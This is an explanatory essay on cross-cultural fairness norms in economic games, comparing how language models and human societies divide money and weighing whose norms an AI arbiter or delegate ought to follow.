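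Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once. Affonso reports that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation. Much of the developer effect seems to come from Anthropic, whose four most capable models all scored between 69% and 71.5%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing which of those two companies made a model does little to predict how often it cooperates.

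Successive models from one company can also behave very differently. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The larger figure for OpenAI, a 33-fold fall, compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano one, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. But a business that upgraded from one Mini model to the next would still have seen its agent behave very differently without changing its instructions. Developers have since released newer models, and these shifts give little reason to assume that the figures apply to them.

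Average cooperation rates also don't show why a model cooperates. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Gemini's behavior resembles that of a proposer who offers half out of fear of refusal. Claude seems more to be following a norm, although Affonso notes that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

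Models that cooperated more did not demand less when bargaining, so a model's cooperativeness also does not reveal its norms about fair shares. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the total, close to the human average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

### Generous and undemanding

Several studies find that models give away more than people do. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) covers four models, three of which gave more than human players in the dictator game. Three of the four were also willing to accept lower offers than human responders were in the ultimatum game.

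Such results are hard to interpret because the model has no use for the money and loses nothing by giving it away. Its choice may be closer to a spectator's opinion about other people's money than to a person's gift in a dictator game. If an agent plays with its user's money, giving it away has a real cost, but the user bears it.

People may nevertheless want such generosity. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,658 people judged how socially appropriate choices were when made by a person and when made by a language model on a person's behalf. In the dictator game, they judged every split that favoured the dictator's side as less appropriate from a model than from a person. A model that gave exactly as much as people do would therefore fall short of what these participants expected. In the ultimatum game, they did not judge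 refusing a low offer to be more appropriate when a model had made the offer.

Studies that call models "human-like" may also be measuring how typical their answers are. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, describes a comparison by Mei and colleagues in which, on average across games, a model's response was more probable under the distribution of human responses than a randomly chosen person's response. A model can achieve this by always giving the most common answer. If half of all people offer 50% and the rest offer many different amounts, a model that always offers 50% will score higher than people do on average, while showing none of their variety.

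### Changing the norm from inside

Changing one word in a prompt can change how generously a model behaves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in the dictator game. The model gave away 49.1% of the money when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when that word was changed to selfish. With a neutral prompt it gave 46.4%, almost as much as when it was described as generous.

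The researchers then looked for differences in the model's internal activity between the two prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked out 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total. Then they kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the values of 328 of these features with their values under the "selfish" prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when they replaced the values of 328 other features from the set. The first 328 features therefore help cause the giving.

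From these differences, Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that runs from selfish to generous. Steering the model toward generous made it give more in the dictator game, contribute more to a common pot and offer more as proposer in the ultimatum game. It also raised the lowest offer the model would accept. The vector hardly affected the model's answers to arithmetic-style puzzles, so it didn't just raise every number the model gave.

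One such direction could not reproduce the differences between human societies. In this experiment, offers and demands rose and fell together, whereas the Aché made high offers but were ready to accept anything. A developer who used the direction to raise an agent's offers to the Aché level would also make the agent demand more.

### Standing in for another society

Researchers can instead describe a society in the prompt and have the model act as one of its members. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, did this for the Hadza, the Machiguenga, the Tsimane, the Aché, the Orma and the Yanomami, a people of the Venezuelan and Brazilian Amazon. They searched the web for each group's characteristics and had a language model turn the most relevant passages into a cultural profile. They then gave the profile to GPT-3.5 and told it to respond as a representative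 member of the group. The resulting "synthetic cultural agents" played the dictator and ultimatum games by answering yes or no to each split, in steps of 10%, with 100 repetitions.

The agents' behaviour differed significantly between societies, and some of the differences matched those found in people. The Machiguenga and Tsimane agents were more self-interested than the Aché agent, and Machiguenga and Tsimane people also offered less than Aché people. González Bonorino and colleagues describe the resemblance as qualitative. A closer comparison would be difficult because people in the dictator role usually name one amount, whereas these agents could agree to several.

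The agents also rejected ultimatum offers more often than the real people had. This is a serious failure, because the Aché, Tsimane and Machiguenga rarely refused offers, which is one of the clearest differences between them and students. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect recent growth in markets and communities, which could make people more willing to punish. That is possible, but if any mismatch with the old data can be explained as social change, no result could show that the method had failed.

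The matches are not strong evidence either. Henrich's results had been public for more than twenty years, so they may have been in GPT-3.5's training text. The profiles relied mostly on sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, which González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge are mostly the work of WEIRD writers. An agent built this way may behave as outsiders think a Tsimane villager would. As a better test, the researchers propose making predictions for a group that nobody has studied and then running the games there. Their Yanomami agent made fairly selfish offers but often refused low ones, and they have no human data to compare these predictions with.

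Other kinds of persona have had partial success. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) describes personas built from 21 measures of people's economic behaviour. In the ultimatum game, these personas brought the model's responses to offers closer to human data but worked less well for the offers it made. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Instruct to answer survey questions as an average person from a named country, its answers moved slightly closer to that country's, but it still represented rich and Western countries better than others.

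### Survey answers and the pull of rich countries

The claim that language models are culturally Western comes mainly from surveys and psychological tests. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue et al., 2023) found that models' performance on such tests most resembled that of people from WEIRD societies, and that the resemblance declined as societies became less like these, with a correlation of −0.70. The models' responses were also an outlier compared with those of people around the world, so resembling Westerners most does not mean answering just as they do.

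In later work by Qi and colleagues, a country's wealth predicted how well the model fit it better than whether the country was Western, and the model represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. If that result holds, choosing a model from a different developer may do little to widen the range of values available, at least for stated preferences.

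Zhou and colleagues asked whether a less Western model would be better. They had five models answer the World Values Survey, which Herrmann and colleagues had used for attitudes to tax evasion and fare dodging. They compared each model's answers with those of every country to see whether the match was closer for Western countries. An answer counted as a human rights violation if at least two of three language models judged that it violated any article of a human rights charter. They report that the less Western-aligned models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that counted as violations.

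In the table, a higher number in the second column means a stronger lean towards Western countries. The other columns give the share of answers that violated each charter.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | ASEAN charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
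| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The difference of two to four percentage points appears only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which leaned furthest towards Western countries, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration. Under the charter of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate. GPT-4 had the lowest rate under every charter, which may be because it is more capable or because OpenAI trained it more carefully to avoid offensive answers. Five models are too few to separate the effects of capability and training from those of cultural leaning.

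The measure of violations also has problems. The answer that opposition candidates in the country's elections are prevented from running "fairly often" counted as a violation. That is a claim about what happens, and someone who makes it may well defend political rights. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM also served as judges, so they were partly judging their own answers. Zhou and colleagues checked the judges against human annotations of 150 answers and found 91% agreement. But if only about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never found any would be right about 86% of the time.

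Some of the violations are real. BLOOM's responses agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. But Llama-3's responses also agreed with the first statement, and GPT-3.5's with the second. The experiment does not establish that making a model less Western makes it more likely to violate rights. The concern that some widely held norms conflict with human rights doesn't depend on this experiment, because the survey itself records people's agreement with such statements.

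### Western answers and conduct in games

There is fairly good evidence that models' survey answers lean towards those of people in rich and Western countries, although most of it concerns models from 2024 or earlier. This doesn't show that the models' fairness norms are Western, because the World Values Survey mainly covers topics such as family, trust, religion and government. A model could give typical Dutch answers about immigration and still divide money in a way that few Dutch people would.

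The case is much weaker in the games. Most of the twelve models failed to match Bin Tareaf's human averages, which come overwhelmingly from WEIRD samples. This doesn't show that the models resemble another group, because the benchmark includes no other population to compare them with. Llama-3.1's average gift of 46.4% is close to the 47% that adults in Missouri gave, but an equal split was also the most common gift among Orma herders in Kenya. Some of the commercial models gave generously and accepted low offers, which is closer to how the Aché played than to how students in Pittsburgh did.

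Better tests would use situations in which societies clearly disagree, such as the lottery prize that divided Norwegian and Chinese spectators, or the offers above half that some Au responders refused. None of the studies above gave a model the lottery task or checked whether it would refuse offers above half. Even a single result from such a test would be weak evidence, because a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the wording of a prompt. A developer who wants to know which norm the translators' agent follows would have to test that agent with its own system prompt, in each language its users speak, and again whenever the underlying model changes.

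## From what people do to what an AI ought to do

Suppose a developer has tested the translators' agent and measured the norms of the people who will use it. These results alone don't tell the developer whether to change the agent. Getting from a measured norm to a target for an AI system takes an argument, which in its simplest form is:

1. In experiments, most members of a population divide money by some rule N.
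2. N is therefore that population's fairness norm.
3. An AI system that divides money among members of a population ought to follow that population's fairness norm.
4. So an AI system that divides money among these people ought to follow N.

Premises 1 and 2 describe people. The word "ought" first appears in premise 3, and without that premise the conclusion doesn't follow, however good the data are. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that statements about what is do not by themselves entail a statement about what ought to be.

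*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) applies Hume's distinction to research on language models. The paper compares an early version of GPT-3 with survey data on values in different countries. It counts people's beliefs about right and wrong as part of what "is", because such a belief is a fact about the person who holds it. An argument that starts from injunctive norms instead of descriptive ones therefore still needs premise 3.

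### Reasons to follow a local norm

One reason to accept premise 3 is legitimacy. The people who live with an agent's decisions did not choose its developer and cannot vote the developer out. If the agent follows a rule they already accept, most of them can at least endorse the result. But this reason is weaker when fewer people accept the rule. In a country with 45% meritocrats, 30% libertarians and 25% egalitarians, an agent that followed the most common view would overrule more than half the population.

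Predictability is another reason. People make plans around the norms they expect others to follow, so a translator who took a job expecting an equal split has a complaint if the agent pays by hours, whether or not the equal split is right. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Both may be subject to the same principle of driving on the side that law and custom designate. Someone who thinks morality is the same everywhere can accept local rules of division on similar grounds. But the argument depends on a shared expectation, which the two translators don't have. A rule the agent announced before they started work would serve them just as well as a custom.

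The developer also has reason to doubt her own view of fairness. If she is American, her sense of a fair share comes from a society near one end of the measured range, and she would probably have a different one if she had grown up elsewhere. But doubting her own view doesn't give her evidence for anyone else's. Agreement among a thousand people would be strong evidence if each had worked out the answer separately, but it is much weaker if they learned it from one another. Her doubt may be a better reason to let the translators decide for themselves than to copy the norms of either one's society.

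These reasons give premise 3 some support, but none of them makes it neutral. Harman discusses a similar rule, described earlier by the philosopher Richard Brandt, that an act is wrong for a person if the moral principles of that person's society imply that it is wrong. Harman finds the rule implausible and doubts that it is relativist, since it looks like a moral principle for everyone. Premise 3 also applies to everyone, because it requires developers everywhere to defer to local norms, so a developer can't defend it by claiming that no principle holds everywhere.

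### When people do less than they approve of

A developer who takes premise 1 literally will copy descriptive norms, but people often give less than they think right. Niszczota and Antoniou, in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a formula that shows how this can happen. In it, anyone who falls short of a norm pays a psychological cost that grows with the square of the shortfall. For a dictator who gives away a share c of a sum of 1, when the norm is c*, this means

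U = (1 − c) − γ(c* − c)², when c is below c*

Here γ is how much the dictator minds breaking the norm. The dictator's best choice is to give c* − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. A dictator who accepts an equal split as the norm (c* = 0.5) gives a quarter of the money if γ = 2 and nothing if γ = 1. The gift stays below half however large γ is, so in a population of such people, everyone would give less than the half they all agree is right.

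An AI agent that copied what people give in the dictator game would copy their self-interest along with their fairness norm. If the agent has no money of its own at stake, it has no reason to copy the self-interest. The gap between what people give and what they judge appropriate can be large. Students give 20% to 30% on average, while the British adults whom Niszczota and Antoniou surveyed judged an equal split the most appropriate. Out of 10 pounds, that is a difference of at least two pounds, although some of it may arise because students differ from other adults.

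Antisocial punishment shows what can go wrong when an agent copies what people do. Suppose a developer builds an agent that can fine members of an online community, and trains it on the fines that students in Muscat and Athens imposed on one another. The agent will learn to fine some of the members who contribute most. The usual reasons for following a local norm do not justify these fines. Nobody asked the students whether people ought to fine generous partners, and residents of every country in the sixteen-city experiment leaned towards condemning free riding. Revenge explains much of this punishment, so it may not follow a shared rule. The developer also does not need much confidence in her own ethics to see that the fines did not benefit those groups.

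An agent that followed injunctive norms would probably avoid this mistake, but only because of what people happen to approve of. If 70% of a community's members thought it right to fine anyone who makes the others look bad by contributing more, premise 3 would require the agent to fine generous members. A developer who refused to build such an agent would need to limit premise 3, for example by ruling that the agent must never make people worse off for helping the group. She could defend that limit, but she would not have found it by measuring the community's norms.

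Acceptance of luck is a harder case. In the study of 60 countries, majorities of spectators in China and India opposed redistributing a lottery prize. Spectators' choices show what people approve of more directly than gifts in a dictator game do. A Norwegian developer may think it unfair that one worker gets six dollars and the other nothing, but she can't point to an obvious mistake. The spectators knew that a lottery had decided the payments, and leaving the prize alone doesn't defeat any purpose they share. If legitimacy and modesty ever justify following a norm that a developer dislikes, they should justify it here.

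Even so, the loser hasn't consented just because the majority approves of the outcome. The developer also has to know what the majority approved of. Spectators who thought that fate had picked the winner, or who were reluctant to override an existing allocation, have not endorsed random inequality. If she defers to the majority on lottery prizes but refuses to fine generous members, she needs a reason for treating the two cases differently. One possible reason is that nobody takes anything from the worker who loses the lottery, while the generous member loses money for helping.

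### What the origin of a norm implies

Offers to strangers rose with market integration across fifteen populations. If people learned to be even-handed with strangers by trading with them, this history could count for or against the norm.

A fairness norm loses support if the belief behind it would have spread whether or not it was true. Suppose that towns whose people thought strangers deserved nearly half did more trade, and other towns then copied them. A Missourian's strong feeling that an offer of 20% is unfair would result from this process, so it would not be evidence that the offer is unfair. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it explains a belief in a way that removes a reason to trust it.

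But this argument works against almost any norm. The Hadza norm for strangers presumably also spread because it suited people's way of life. A developer who debunks both norms still has to divide the money, but has no measured norm left to use. A norm's causal history can also include good reasons for holding it. Trade may have helped people notice that strangers have much the same needs as their neighbours. The debunking argument also depends on the claim that markets caused the change, which the data don't establish.

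On the more favourable reading, people developed the norm for dealing with strangers, which many AI agents must also do. An agent that buys, sells and negotiates will deal mostly with strangers, so this norm may suit it better than one for relatives or neighbours.

But a norm can spread because it helps trade, even if it is unfair to some of the people it affects. Two merchants may easily agree to split a gain equally when it comes at a third person's expense. To treat the norm's success as a reason to adopt it, the developer has to assume that the exchanges it makes possible are worth having, which is another claim about what ought to be. AI agents also differ from strangers in a market, since an agent may have a complete record of both parties' past dealings, or may advise an Ik family about neighbours they have known all their lives. And being even-handed doesn't settle whether the translators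 should get 450 dollars each or be paid in proportion to the hours they worked.

Neither reading shows whether the norm is correct. The favourable reading is more useful to a developer because it draws attention to the task. A norm that suits one-off sales may be a bad choice for dividing food in a village.

### Relativism

Arguments from variation to the nature of morality are old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because people disagree about what is good. Harman separates three more precise claims that people call moral relativism:

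- Two people can be subject to different moral demands, with no more basic moral demand on both of them that explains the difference.
- Moral judgments are incomplete unless they refer to some morality, just as "George is tall" is incomplete until we know whether the comparison is with men in general or with basketball players.
- Two moral judgments about the same case can truly conflict and both be right.

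The driving example doesn't support the first claim, since Jack and Mary share a principle. To defend it, Harman argues that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of non-moral facts, a failure of reasoning or a mental defect. By accepting a demand, he means intending to act on it. He then argues that people can reject each other's moral demands without any such failing. His main example comes from Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest, who did not seem to accept as strong a rule against making animals suffer as middle-class Americans did. If both assumptions hold, different moral demands apply to the two groups.

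Harman's view implies that one translator may be subject to a demand for equal pay and the other to a demand for pay by hours, but it doesn't follow that the agent should use local norms. On his account, a demand applies to those who accept it, and the agent's developers decide how it divides money. A developer who sincerely thinks that luck should not determine pay is subject to that demand even when she builds a product for China. Harman thinks she would misuse moral language if she called Chinese spectators wrong by a standard they don't accept, but she could still decline to build an agent that acts on their standard.

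Relativists don't have to accept every local norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) lists David Wong with Harman among prominent defenders of forms of relativism. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong argues that morality has functions, one of which is to make cooperation possible. Several moralities can be adequate, but a morality that fails at these functions is not. Equal pay and pay by hours worked could both pass this test. A rule that fines generous members probably could not, because it discourages the behaviour that cooperation depends on. Johnson and colleagues reach a similar position without calling it relativism. They hold that several conflicting values can be legitimate, though some may be more coherent, more inclusive or better suited to a situation than others.

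### Universalism and better information

Universalists think that at least some moral truths hold for everyone. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch defends a strong version of this view, which holds that there are irreducible moral truths, and argues that disagreement does not undermine it. On this view, a survey of 60 countries shows only what people believe about fair shares, just as a survey about the causes of a disease would show only what people believe causes it. A universalist developer has to find the correct principle by other means. That principle may be a general one that permits different local rules, like the principle about driving.

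Much of the dispute between relativists and universalists is about whether people would still disagree if they knew all the facts. Brandt proposed testing moral judgments against the attitudes people would have if they were impartial, fully and vividly informed, and free from abnormal states such as insanity or exhaustion. If everyone's attitudes converged under these conditions, the shared judgment would be justified for everyone. Doris and Stich (2005), in *As a Matter of Fact*, argue that evidence about real cultures makes such convergence unlikely.

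Their first example is again the Hopi. Brandt learned that Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. He looked for a factual belief that would explain why nobody objected, such as that animals feel no pain or are rewarded in an afterlife for suffering, but the Hopi believed neither. He concluded that the difference was in basic attitude.

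Doris and Stich add newer evidence from the United States, where the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent job enquiries to hundreds of employers. The applicant admitted either to killing a man in a fight after the man insulted him or to stealing a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they analysed, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. Doris and Stich see this as a disagreement about honour that more facts would probably not resolve. Doris and Alexandra Plakias developed the argument further in 2008.

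Michele Moody-Adams had already raised a difficulty for such examples in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She argued that acts take their meaning from their setting, so an outsider can rarely be sure that two cultures are judging the same act. This resembles the worry that the Machiguenga and the Los Angeles students were playing different games under the same rules. Mark Alfano thinks most apparent clashes between cultures arise because people are ignorant of the facts or weigh shared values differently, according to *Moral Psychology*, Syndicate's discussion of his book.

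Alfano's view is of limited help to an agent. Both translators may value equality and effort, but if one gives more weight to equality and the other to effort, they still want different payments. From a shared list of values, the agent can learn which considerations matter, but not how much each is worth in dollars.

The fairness experiments meet some of Brandt's conditions. Spectators are impartial, and the researchers told them how one worker came to have the money. But nobody checked whether Norwegian and Chinese spectators had the same beliefs about luck, or whether they would choose differently after hearing each other's reasons. The gap in their choices is therefore weak evidence that fully informed people would disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* suggests that the differences between northern and southern Americans might well persist under ideal conditions,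 but adds that this would not refute all versions of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Some realists don't expect everyone to come to agree on those facts.

### How much a shared core settles

Another argument for universalism appeals to agreement between cultures. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. The judgments they found were almost always favourable. They take this as evidence that people across cultures share moral rules.

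The fact that people agree a behaviour is good doesn't by itself show what an AI ought to do, so a developer who wants to use that agreement needs something like premise 3. The result does make the hard case of the generous contributors easier, because a rule that fines people who help their group conflicts with a value that seems to be very widespread.

Agreement on the seven values settles much less about how large each share should be. Everyone can approve of dividing a disputed resource and still disagree about whether to divide it equally, by hours worked or by need. Two of the values also seem to conflict in the lottery task. A spectator who splits the prize could appeal to fair division, and one who leaves it with the winner could appeal to respect for prior possession. Norwegian and Chinese spectators could therefore share all seven values and still make opposite choices.

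### Norms for people and norms for machines

Premise 3 also assumes that an AI system should follow the norms that people have for one another. The experiments by Niszczota and Antoniou test this assumption. In September 2025 they asked a representative sample of 1,153 British adults to rate all eleven whole-pound splits of £10 in a dictator game. About half heard that a person was making the decision, and the rest heard that the person had delegated it to a language model. In October, 1,505 American adults rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. In some versions both players were human, and in others a model was either the proposer or the responder.

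The ratings ran in four steps from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer in their group. The method therefore measures what people think others approve of, which may differ from their private opinions.

The table shows how much the average rating changed when a model took the place of a person.

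| Other player's share, out of 10 | Model gives this share as dictator | Person refuses a model's offer | Model refuses a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

In the dictator game, the changes were too large to attribute to chance for gifts of up to 7 pounds. For refusals of a model's offer, only the changes for offers above half were too large to attribute to chance. None of the changes in the last column was clearly different from zero.

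Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for people and models alike. The largest drops in ratings were about 0.2, equivalent to three in ten raters moving one step down the scale. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect a model not to be stingy when nobody can refuse its decision. But the rating of an equal split fell by almost as much as that of any other division. If participants had only wanted models to be more generous, that rating should have fallen less, so some may have disliked leaving the decision to a model.

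The ultimatum results suggest that a model can also be too generous. Participants thought it more appropriate to refuse an offer of 8 out of 10 when it came from a model, even though refusing left both sides with nothing. Niszczota and Antoniou think this is because such an offer is unfair to the person the model represents. They found no similar objection to a model that refuses offers on someone's behalf.

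These are judgments about single decisions, and people may behave differently from how they judge. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people refused generous offers from an AI less often than those from a person. The British sample rated only the dictator game and the American sample only the ultimatum game, so differences between their results could reflect the country as well as the game. Both countries are WEIRD, and nobody has run this study with Hadza, Chinese or Indian participants. If an agent ought to follow the norms that people hold for AI systems, the experiments on norms between people may not supply its target.

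### Delegate, arbiter and adviser

The right norm for an agent also depends on whether it acts for one side, decides between two sides or helps a person decide.

A delegate acts for one party and usually spends that party's money. It has special reason to follow its user's norms, because generosity costs the user and the user may have to answer for a stingy offer. But the other party hasn't agreed to those norms and may treat the delegate differently from a person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three, where any two players could agree to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all were human.

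In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round, 0.73 pounds compared with 0.88. Others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the agreements they joined. The gap was almost the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf (0.15 pounds) or as independent (0.16 pounds).

People in this sample gave AI players less, but that is no reason for a delegate to accept less. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that when agents represent people, an unfair division between agents can become an unfair division between those people. A developer who built the measured discount into a delegate would leave the delegate's users with less.

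Delegates may also change the norms they are supposed to follow. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that human negotiators consistently proposed fair trades without any explicit incentive to do so, possibly because they thought their counterparts were people who valued fairness. The paper suggests that people may bargain harder once they know they face models that concede easily, and that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents may weaken their norms of fairness. These are predictions, not results, but if they are right, a norm measured before agents become common may no longer describe the people who deal with them.

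An arbiter, such as the translators' agent, divides money between other people and has no side, so it has no special reason to follow either translator's norm. The best available evidence comes from spectators, who also had no side, but they were humans judging as humans, and Niszczota and Antoniou did not ask about an AI in this role. Predictability matters more for an arbiter than modesty. If the agent states its rule before the work begins, both translators can object, negotiate or turn down the job.

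An AI adviser leaves the decision to its user, so it can use some measured norms without premise 3. It needs only a forecast to tell a user that Au responders may refuse an offer of 60%, but it needs a moral premise once the user asks what would be fair. It could then describe both equal pay and pay by hours, say who tends to favour each, and let the user choose. The order in which it presents them may still influence the choice, and a small effect repeated across millions of conversations could change what most people do. A developer who later measured those users' norms would partly be measuring the effect of the AI's advice.

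## Choosing a reference population

An arbiter can announce its rule before the work begins, but somebody has to choose that rule. A developer who wants to base the rule on more than her own opinion needs a reference population, the group whose norms or judgments the system will follow. That group could be as small as her staff or as large as everyone alive.

The sixty-country study is a good test case because its spectators faced the same decision an AI arbiter would. Suppose a lottery has given one of two workers six dollars, and the arbiter, like the spectators, can leave the split at $6/$0 or change it to $4.50/$1.50 or $3/$3. Almås and colleagues found that countries disagree mainly about whether inequality from luck is fair, so the choice of population should matter a great deal here.

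| Reference population | What the arbiter does with the six dollars |
|---|---|
| Developers and raters | Depends on where the company hires |
| The user | Depends on whether the user won or lost |
| The society where the system operates | Shares it in Norway, leaves it alone in China |
| Everyone affected | The two workers may cancel each other out |
| Humanity, counted by head | Close to evenly divided |
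| Humanity, counted by country | Moves at least some of it |
| People as they would judge if better informed | Unknown |

### Developers and raters

A company's own staff and raters are the easiest people to consult, since their judgments already shape the system. If the company states its view of luck openly, others can also hold it to that view. But nobody affected by the arbiter chose these people, and the company probably chose them for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as wages or fluency in English.

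Almås and colleagues (2020) ranked countries from least to most inequality left after a lottery. The Philippines came 23rd and Kenya 43rd, though some of that gap may be chance. A company that moved its rating work from Manila to Nairobi might therefore make its arbiter more willing to leave the six dollars with the winner, even though its users' views had not changed.

### The user

When an AI system acts as arbiter, its user could be the winner, the loser or the platform that hired them both. An even split would move three dollars from the winner to the loser. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) cites experiments in which people with a stake in the division made self-serving choices and favoured their own group. So once the workers know who won, their answers are poor evidence of what they think is fair.

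It would be more useful to ask the workers before the draw. Each then has an even chance of winning six dollars, worth three dollars on average, so neither expects to lose by agreeing to share. If both want to share, the arbiter can split the prize, and if both want to gamble, it can leave the prize with the winner. But the workers may disagree, and many disputes reach an arbiter only after the result is known. If the platform chose instead, it would have little stake in the split, because it pays six dollars either way, but it would be choosing for two people who depend on it for work.

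### The society where the system operates

The arguments from legitimacy and predictability favour local norms, and they work well for a dispute between two neighbours in Oslo. It is harder to say which norms are local when the work is online. Almås and colleagues recruited all their workers through one international marketplace, so a spectator in Oslo or Shanghai was probably dividing money between people who lived somewhere else. The relevant society could be that of the winner, the loser, the platform or the client, each of which may be in a different country.

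Even when it is clear which place's norms should apply, people there disagree. In the experiment with pairs of children, 62% of adults in Norway fully equalised the children's pay, compared with 19% in Shanghai, according to NHH. An arbiter that always split the money equally in Norway would overrule 38% of the adults there, and one that never did so in Shanghai would overrule 19%.

### Everyone affected

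It seems reasonable to give everyone affected by a decision a say in it, wherever they live. The two workers are clearly affected. If the arbiter will treat later cases the same way, so are the workers who enter later lotteries on the platform.

Who is affected depends on what the arbiter could do. If it can only move money between the two workers, it affects mainly them, but if it could also send the six dollars to a flood victim, every flood victim has an interest in the decision. Somebody therefore has to choose which options the arbiter has before anyone can list the people affected, and that choice already leaves some people out.

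With only two workers, the winner may want all six dollars and the loser may want an even split. Giving more weight to the person with more at stake doesn't settle the disagreement, because each stands to gain or lose the same three dollars. The arbiter could count a dollar as worth more to the poorer worker, but that assumes a view about fairness.

### Humanity, by head or by country

Including everyone alive avoids having to decide who is affected, but it requires data on everyone, which nobody has. Even the sixty-country study leaves out countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Saudi Arabia.

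The arbiter also has to decide whether to count people or countries. China and India are two countries out of sixty, or 3%. With about 1.4 billion people each, they have roughly 45% of the sixty countries' population. Majorities in both opposed redistributing gains from luck. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people in China and India would leave all six dollars with the winner, and that 30% would do so in each of the other 58 countries. The share of "humanity" that would leave the prize alone is then:

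- counting each country equally: (2 × 70% + 58 × 30%) / 60 = 31%
- counting each person equally: 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 30% = 48%

So the same opinions are a clear minority by one count and nearly half by head. The true share by head could be higher still, because seven of the world's nine most populous countries (China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Russia) are in the half of the 2020 ranking that left more inequality after a lottery. The United States and Brazil are the exceptions. If 35% of people outside China and India would leave the prize alone, the total by head rises to 51%, and an arbiter that followed the majority of humanity would leave it alone too.

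The count by country is less sensitive to such assumptions. Il Sole 24 Ore reported an average inequality score of 0.366 after a lottery. Leaving the money at 6/0 scores 1, so at most 37% of spectators can have done that. Most countries had samples of similar size, so an arbiter that weighted countries equally would move at least some of the money.

The best argument for weighting norms by population is that each person's view should matter equally. Weighting countries equally gives one Norwegian about 260 times the influence of one Chinese person. But with population weights, the norms of small peoples such as the Hadza, who number little more than a thousand, could never affect the result, however well those norms work for them.

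Giving each society equal weight, instead of each country, would count the Hadza as much as China, but the result would depend on what counts as a society. Papua New Guinea, where the Au and the Gnau live, has more than 800 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. If each language community were a society, the country would get over a tenth of the total weight, though it has about a thousandth of the world's population.

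### People as they would judge if better informed

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. An AI that applied this idea to the six dollars would discount the views of spectators who misunderstood the lottery or chose carelessly.

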